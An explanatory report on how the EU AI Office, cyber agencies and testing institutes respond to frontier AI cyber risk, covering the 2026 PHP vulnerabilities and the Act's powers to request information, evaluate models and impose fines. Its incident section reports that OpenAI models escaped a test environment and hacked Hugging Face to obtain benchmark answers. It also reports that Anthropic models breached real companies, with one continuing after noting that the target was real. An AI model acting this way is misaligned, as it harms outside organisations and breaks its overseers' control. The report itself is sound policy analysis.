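# Government responses to frontier AI cyber risk: information requests, warnings to businesses and testing before release

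## What is frontier AI cyber risk, and which public bodies deal with it?

Frontier AI cyber risk is the danger that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, will break into computer systems or help people do so who previously couldn't. In the summer of 2026, these models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A model stops counting as frontier when better ones appear, although it keeps the same capabilities. Legislators need a more fixed threshold, so the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations).

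Skill at breaking into systems comes largely with skill at programming, because a model that can write and correct software can also find the mistakes that would let an intruder in. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, the code that takes advantage of it an exploit, and the repair a patch. Defenders also have to find vulnerabilities, so the same model is useful to both attackers and defenders. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale.

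### Misuse, attacks by the model itself, and theft

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which criminals or hackers working for a state use a model to attack someone. In April 2026, the UK minister Liz Kendall wrote to business leaders that serious attacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that AI models were becoming able to do this skilled work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. States are also interested, and Russian hackers have adapted and retrained openly available models for intelligence purposes, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

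In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and gave support in 337 of them. Most of the successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency had not seen AI enable a new class of attack in a real incident, according to techUK's summary of the review, *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). The case for worrying about misuse therefore rests mainly on speed, cost and where the trend is heading.

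A model can also attack outside systems when nobody wants it to, by breaking into a third party's computer while carrying out a task, often a security test. This can happen even if no criminal is involved and the model hasn't been released publicly. The best-known cases of 2026 happened during developers' tests, with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off so that the testers could measure what the model could do.

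The remaining risk is theft of the model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer being able to monitor or withdraw it. There is little public evidence on this risk. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude did not exfiltrate itself, meaning copy itself out of the company's control, in any of the three breaches. This is reassuring about only one route to theft, since a human spy or an ordinary intruder could also take the file.

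A remedy for one of these risks may do little for another. Keeping a dangerous model away from the public limits misuse, but it does not stop an attack that starts inside the developer's test environment, and it fails if someone steals the weights. Testing before release helps to predict misuse, but the attacks by models themselves took place during tests.

### Why speed and cost matter: the PHP flaws

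PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. In October 2026 its maintainers published urgent patches for two vulnerabilities that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about them since at least 2024, but its security team saw no practical way to exploit them, and work on a repair stalled. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) reports that AI agents then helped to identify how an attack could work and to test the fixes. Another account, a Wall Street Journal report cited in LBC's *'Millions' of exploitation attempts as 'critical' flaw sees websites taken offline* (2026), credits the discovery to a researcher at the security company Calif, who used an advanced OpenAI model in August. On the Foundation's account,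 the flaws were already known, and AI made it easier to work out how to exploit them.

Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, said there were thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaw in the ten hours before it was announced, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions (The Straits Times, *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*). Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts on 17 October, four days before the patch came out. Nobody has explained how those first attackers knew about the flaw.

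Businesses work on a different clock. The median time that organisations took to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon that SecurityWeek reported. They patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. With PHP much depended on who was responsible for the update. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 live websites that had not shown a fixed version on 22 October. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, about 96% of the sites showed a fixed version two days after the patch. On cloud servers, where each owner has to do it, the share was 12.5%, and after two weeks it had reached only 22.7%. (Some Linux systems install a repair without changing the version number, so these figures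 may miss some patched servers.)

Firms sometimes have good reason to delay a patch, because it changes a working system and may cause an outage if they install it untested. According to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said in November that patching had kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network. The patching workload is also growing. In October and November, the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month, about four times the monthly average of 2025.

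The PHP episode did much less damage than the number of attempts suggested. On 26 October SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no publicly reported break-in at a real organisation, but by early November there were some. In Japan, @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reported that intruders had compromised 25 firewalls and management servers, and that about 29 million of the 46 million servers in one count remained vulnerable. The security company Kaspersky attributed the absence of a mass compromise to the difficulty of the attack, which depends on how each server is set up. Precautions also disrupted public services. LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'* reported that 32 UK government services were offline at one point while staff dealt with the flaws.

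### The events of April to July 2026

By the time of the PHP patches, governments had been dealing with frontier models for half a year. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access so they could look for weaknesses in their own products first. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company's reason was that the model might be capable of powering cyberattacks if software makers did not get this head start.

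The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Mythos was a general-purpose model, similar in kind to the one Anthropic already sold. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, a claim that supported its warning but also served its commercial interest. However, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model itself and judged it substantially more capable at attack than any it had assessed before.

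In July, concern shifted from people misusing models to how a model might behave during a test. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that it had detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack carried out from end to end by an autonomous AI agent system. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions on a computer to complete a task. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The Record noted that the company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

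Five days later, OpenAI (2026) stated that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had been measuring their hacking ability on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, in an environment meant to be isolated. The models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test problems. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident. It also said it had deactivated the prototype, which it had never meant to release.

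Two longer accounts followed on 26 August, a 37-page technical report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The analysis is the closest thing to an outside investigation, but OpenAI commissioned it and asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

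OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. The test environment belonged to Irregular, which runs such tests for developers. The models were told in their instructions that there was no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, there was one.

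Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what the software collected to get into a security company. An unreleased research model entered a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

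Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, where the models had broken out of isolation. That description is fair for much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour poorly. In all four of its runs against the same company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The newest model behaved best, but three incidents in three different settings are too few to establish a trend, as Anthropic cautions.

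For a government, the most uncomfortable part is probably how the victims found out. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July learned of the breach only because Anthropic looked for it and told them.

### Which public bodies can do what

Four kinds of public body deal with frontier AI cyber risk, and no single authority covers all of it. Their powers over a model's developer differ greatly from their powers over the businesses that have to defend themselves.

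| Kind of body | Examples | Towards a model developer | Towards other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | AI Office (EU), Federal Trade Commission (US) | Can demand documents and answers, with legal penalties behind the demand | The AI Office supervises models, not their potential victims; the FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy |
| Cyber agency | NCSC (UK), CISA (US), BSI (Germany), ENISA (EU) | Mostly cooperates and shares information | Issues warnings and guidance, and in some cases orders |
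| Testing institute | AISI (UK), CAISI (US) | Tests models that the developer agrees to provide | Publishes or passes on findings |
| Sector supervisor | Central banks and other financial supervisors | Usually has no direct authority | Can require the banks it supervises to manage cyber risk |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies whose main legal task is to supervise general-purpose models. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces general consumer protection and competition law, and can compel a company to produce documents in an investigation.

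Cyber agencies know the most about attacks but usually have the least power over the companies that build the models. The NCSC, the UK's technical authority on cybersecurity, mainly issues guidance, helps after incidents and runs an early-warning service. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mainly supports the member states and their agencies. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) both advises the public and supervises operators of important services.

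AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the technical staff to examine a frontier model, but they do so by agreement, and AISI has no power to compel access. Central banks cannot tell a developer what to release, but they can insist that banks be ready for it.

### Binding demands, voluntary requests and advice

In practice, these instruments differ in what happens to a recipient who ignores them. Ignoring a binding demand can lead to a penalty. In August 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect and it sent a request for information to all the main AI companies, as its vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. All of them replied. Under the Act, a company that fails to answer such a request, or answers falsely, risks a fine.

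Refusing a voluntary request carries no such penalty. When AISI asks to test a model, the developer can legally refuse or set conditions, though refusing might embarrass it publicly.

An organisation that receives official advice still decides whether to follow it and bears the risk. During the PHP emergency, the NCSC said organisations that could not patch immediately "should consider taking the system offline", as quoted in The News International's *PHP security vulnerability triggers millions of exploit attempts, Cloudflare warns*. A private company could have read this advice and kept its system online. Some public bodies did act, including the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, which took its website down and said it was following guidance.

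One notice can belong to two of these categories, depending on whom it applies to. On 26 October CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, added the PHP flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are using. Cybernews reported that federal agencies had until 29 October to act. For private firms, the listing was a strong recommendation with no deadline.

Legal force also has a limit that matters for the July incidents, because a company can only report what it knows. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked a full picture, that it sometimes learned of cases from the press, and that companies did not always seem aware of what their agents were doing. The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Anthropic's own dates support Virkkunen's last point. Its earliest breach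 happened in April and it found all three on 24 July, so if a regulator had asked in June whether its models had broken into anyone's systems, the company could have answered no in good faith.

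## What can the European Commission require from a model developer?

The EU's AI Act imposes ongoing duties on developers, including keeping track of incidents, and gives the Commission powers to check compliance. The Commission would learn little from questioning a developer that had kept no record of what its models did. The duties apply to any company, wherever it is based, that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

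These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, did not change these dates.

The breaches of April and July 2026 therefore happened when developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The Commission can now ask about those events, but it is less clear whether it could fine a developer for conduct during that first year.

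### Notification, documentation and safety

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk within two weeks of the model passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can usually tell early that a model will pass the threshold, because they have to reserve computing capacity for training. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before a large training run begins. The Commission may therefore hear of a model well before its release, though there may not yet be a finished model to test.

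A developer can contest the classification with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It generally can't use its safeguards as evidence, so a model that could write exploits still counts even if safeguards prevent it from doing so. The duties apply while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office. This power could become important for cyber risk if smaller models catch up with today's frontier models.

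Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. The developer must write technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless they carry systemic risk.

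Most of the duties that bear on cyber risk are in Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it cause harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from the model's development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
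- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft.

The Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning finished products, and the European Commission borrows that definition for models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of a few credentials would not clearly qualify. But the Commission considers that the duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies itself to an outside system.

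On that reading, a model that breaks into another company's computers probably causes a reportable incident if the breach is serious. A developer could argue for a narrower reading, under which only attacks on the model or its infrastructure count. The Commission's interpretations would not settle the argument, because its guidelines are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

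### Which models and which moment

Many of these duties depend on whether a model has been placed on the EU market, which means it has been first supplied for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity. The model can be supplied through a download, a cloud service or an API, and it can be free. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or if it affects people's rights there.

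The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. There is a dispute over how far this exclusion covers a model still in testing. Both sides can cite the Act, one relying on the exclusion and the other on Article 55, which expressly mentions risks from development.

Developers often train a base model once, then improve it and sell the results under new names. The European Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one large training run as the same model. A product released in late 2026 may therefore still benefit from the 2027 deadline, if the developer first placed that model on the market before August 2025. Outsiders often can't tell whether the deadline applies, because that may depend on unpublished details of the training.

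### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 calls for state-of-the-art evaluation but gives little detail about what that involves. The details are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted over nine months. It describes how a developer should assess a model, decide whether its risks are acceptable and report the result. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to need it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

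Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission places some trust in signatories, but following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

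Under the Code, each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages risk across its models. In the Framework, the company defines levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and explains whether governments influence its decisions to proceed. It must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

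Before release, the signatory must also complete a full risk assessment of the model. The assessment must always cover four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If the signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Lighter evaluations start during development and continue throughout the model's life.

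The results go into a Model Report, which the Code's seventh commitment requires the signatory to give the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later if it has supplied an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office should therefore have the general Framework about a week before release, but it may not have the complete evidence on the model until three weeks after.

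**The AI Act does not require a developer to get a licence or other official approval before releasing a model.** Neither the notification nor the Framework starts a waiting period for the Commission's agreement. The developer writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. This means developers don't have to wait for approval, and the Commission has said it wants to help signatories bring models to the EU market without delay. The drawback is that the AI Office may discover that it disagrees with a developer's assessment only after the model's release.

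The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". An initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that overlooks a breach for three months therefore doesn't miss the deadline, although it may have failed in its duty to keep track of incidents.

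Samwald and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in the Code, which calls for companies to keep records before an incident occurs, because the information that explains it is often scattered and may be overwritten before the company notices. The Code also calls for a company to review its Framework if a serious incident or near miss, including one involving another company's similar model, suggests that the risks from one of its own models are unacceptable.

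### Dialogue and requests for information

In practice, the AI Office begins with talks it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which it held throughout the first year. The European Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not sufficient. The Act also allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it asks for information, access or measures, but a developer cannot insist on one.

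The formal powers over models are as follows.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | The information is necessary to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its work |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states' representatives | The information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk at EU level to investigate |
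| Required measures (Article 93) | Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; some measures have further conditions |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | The developer broke the rules or ignored one of the demands above, intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can send a developer a request for information without suspecting wrongdoing. It can ask for any documents the developer has prepared under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about the developer, and the developer's staff can use a confidential whistleblower channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). These complaints and reports may help the Commission decide what to ask.

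The current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. This gives the developer some protection, because it can check whether a question relates to compliance. The developer can also ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

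### Simple requests and requests by decision

EU law often has two forms of request for information. A company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but if it answers, it must not mislead. It must answer a request made by formal decision. A developer with something to hide could therefore lawfully stay silent until it received a formal decision.

According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, this distinction belongs to Article 75, which covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as products built by the same company as the underlying model. Requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91, which has only one kind of request. Under Article 91(5), the developer "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for failing to comply, even if it has not adopted a formal decision.

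The Commission's procedural rules don't change this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mentions a decision when the Commission wants access to a model, but it does not create a second, weaker kind of request for information. The same company might still receive both a simple request about its chatbot and an Article 91 request, like those of August 2026, about the model behind it. It could lawfully decline to answer only the simple request.

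### Evaluation of the model itself

Documents and answers show what a developer knows and is willing to disclose. To find out what the model can do, the AI Office can evaluate it under Article 92. It can do this if the developer's information was insufficient to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. When it investigates a systemic risk, the AI Office doesn't have to request information first.

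According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may ask for access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which software normally uses to send questions to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. API access alone may reveal little about cyber risk because evaluators would see the model with its usual safeguards, and a refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether the model can write one.

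The implementing regulation goes much further. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can set minimum speeds, which matter when a test requires thousands of attempts. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch how the evaluators test its model.

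The developer must not impose technical constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. If the evaluation is meant to measure hacking ability, this would probably prevent the developer from offering only a version of the model that refuses hacking tasks. The AI Office would also need the staff and facilities to make good use of such access.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any developer, and whether they have had contracts with one during a period covering at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but these checks could narrow the field considerably because experienced testers of frontier models often work for the companies that make them.

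A developer has several protections here:

- The request must give the purpose and reasons for the access, and the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation.
- The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline.
- The developer can object to an expert, although an objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.
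- Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures, which are especially important if they handle the weights.

### Mitigation, restriction and withdrawal

Besides gathering information, the Commission can require a developer to make changes under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes these as measures the Commission may "request", but they are binding because a developer that fails to comply risks a fine.

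The Commission can require three kinds of measure under the article. It can require a developer to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which concerns the EU representatives of foreign developers. It can require steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

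The middle condition could delay the response to a cyber risk. If the Commission learned from a developer's answers that a model could break into hospital networks, this part of Article 93 would not let it order better safeguards straight away. The AI Office would first have to consult the Board, get access to the model and evaluate it. Withdrawal has no separate condition like this, although it is the strongest measure. It only has to meet the general requirement of being necessary and appropriate. A developer facing withdrawal without an evaluation would argue that the measure was disproportionate.

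Recall also works better for a model that the developer runs on its own servers than for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. The timing of any intervention therefore matters much more for open-weight models.

The developer can try to avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the commitments would address the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks them. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies offer remedies without a formal finding against them. He thinks this approach could produce results without years of litigation, but warns that if the Commission accepts vague assurances, developers will conclude that it does not want a confrontation.

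Article 94 also gives developers rights from EU product-safety law. Before taking a measure, the Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. It must also state its exact grounds and tell the developer how to challenge the measure.

In urgent cases, the European Commission's implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. A developer that has followed all the rules could therefore still release a model that worries the Commission.

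This power may face a challenge in court. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in the details of a law, not to give the Commission new powers. The Commission can answer that urgent orders are part of any workable procedure and that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

### Fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or does not comply with a required measure. A developer whose honest answer later proves incomplete should therefore escape a fine if it took proper care, which includes keeping adequate records.

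The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Above that figure the percentage sets the limit:

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
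| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore information requests or refuse access, but this appears to be a mistake. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a single limit for all four grounds for a fine, and the lower figures match an Article 99 rule on misleading answers from providers of AI systems.

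These are upper limits, and the actual fine may be much smaller. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer has made, including under the Code. Using the previous year's turnover also helps fast-growing companies, since a fine in 2026 depends on their revenue in 2025.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see all the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Generally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named can see the rest of the file. If the developer appeals against the fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

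The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. For a breach that ended in September 2026, the deadline would be September 2031, or as late as September 2036 if investigative steps restarted the period.

A fine soon after August 2026 was never likely. The Commission was also slow to issue fines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

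## What has the Commission asked developers, and what has it received?

In the spring of 2026 the Commission could only ask developers to cooperate, because its enforcement powers did not apply until August. Its main concern was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described "good exchanges" but said it was too early to speculate about access.

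OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The access would let officials follow the model's deployment and raise security concerns more directly. Regnier welcomed the offer. He could not yet say who would use the access, but named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible users. When Politico asked how the Commission would keep the wrong people from getting access, he promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

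OpenAI's offer made Anthropic look like the less cooperative company. That may be unfair, because Anthropic can't have refused a request for access to Mythos if the Commission never made one. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether it had, Regnier avoided the question. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic also offered the model to ENISA.

In both cases officials depended on what the companies chose to offer. Virkkunen said this would change in August, when "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were then working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. By the end of July the office was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, Fortune reported.

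### What the companies reported in July

The Commission learned of the July attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic before the attacks became public. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, officials said they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Financial Express quoted one official as saying, "We will see also if we need to follow up more formally."

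The phrase "before they became public" is ambiguous in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The official presumably meant that OpenAI told the Commission before its own statement of 21 July.

Anthropic found its three breaches on 24 July and published them on 30 July. If these counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code of Practice, the five-day deadline for giving notice fell on 29 July, the day before publication.

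The legal status of what the companies sent is also in some doubt. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. Euronews later described the documents from both companies as voluntary disclosures. A company that files a report under the Act accepts, at least for practical purposes, that the Act covers the incident. Sharing documents voluntarily avoids that concession, which could help the company if it later disputes the Commission's authority.

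### The first formal requests

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI could steal a model. It also asked:

- how much access developers give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
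- how they monitor the use of a model after its public release.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The July attacks made this an obvious question, although the August requests dealt more with companies' general practices than with particular incidents.

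Along with the requests, the Commission sent guidance on how external evaluation should work, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She explained that advanced models are becoming harder to assess, so evaluators need considerable expertise and enough time. The guidance probably also gives companies a reason to improve their evaluation arrangements before describing them, because they know what the Commission regards as a proper evaluation.

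Virkkunen has since said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, but the text is less clear. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must do them, and recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing". The detailed expectations about outside evaluators come from the voluntary Code. A developer that has not signed it, such as Meta, could argue that its own staff can do the testing.

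#### When did the requests go out?

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the most precise date for the requests, 24 August. He is a lawyer whose company represents AI developers in the EU, so he was well placed to see them. His date is consistent with Euractiv's report on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers "this week". The law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on the requests by then.

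#### How many companies had to answer questions about safety?

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, along with several Chinese companies, according to dpa (2026). Reports often mention "more than 30" companies but differ on what these companies had to answer.

| Account | Safety and security | Copyright and training data | Total |
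|---|---|---|---|
| Euractiv | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 | Not given |
| Mondaq | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 | Not given |
| Borak | Not given separately | Not given separately | More than 30 |
| dpa | Not given separately | Not given separately | More than 30 |
| TVN24 | About 10 | About 20 | About 30 (sum) |

TVN24's figures come from Virkkunen herself and add up to roughly the total a Commission spokesman gave in August. Euractiv and the law firm may therefore have mistaken that total for the number of companies that received copyright questions.

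Another possible explanation is that every company got a common set of questions and the most advanced developers got more. Mätzler suggests this when he writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In that case, more than 30 companies could have received copyright questions after all. Either way, only about ten had to answer questions about safety and security.

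Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left some developers out of this group because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Being left out therefore does not necessarily mean that a developer had a better record.

#### Could a company have ignored the request?

According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled the August documents "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because Article 91 has no category of simple requests that a company may leave unanswered. dpa described the requests as binding.

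According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission may well intend to work this way, but Article 101 does not require a second request. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, takes the stricter view in The Next Web that refusing one request is enough for a fine.

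If the Commission fined a company for ignoring a "simple" request, the company could still argue in court that the title had led it to believe an answer was optional. All the companies replied to the August requests, so the question hasn't come up.

### Reports of an investigation in October

In October several outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. They relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. According to the summary of Euronews' account in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent the two companies requests about the summer's attacks after judging their voluntary documents insufficient.

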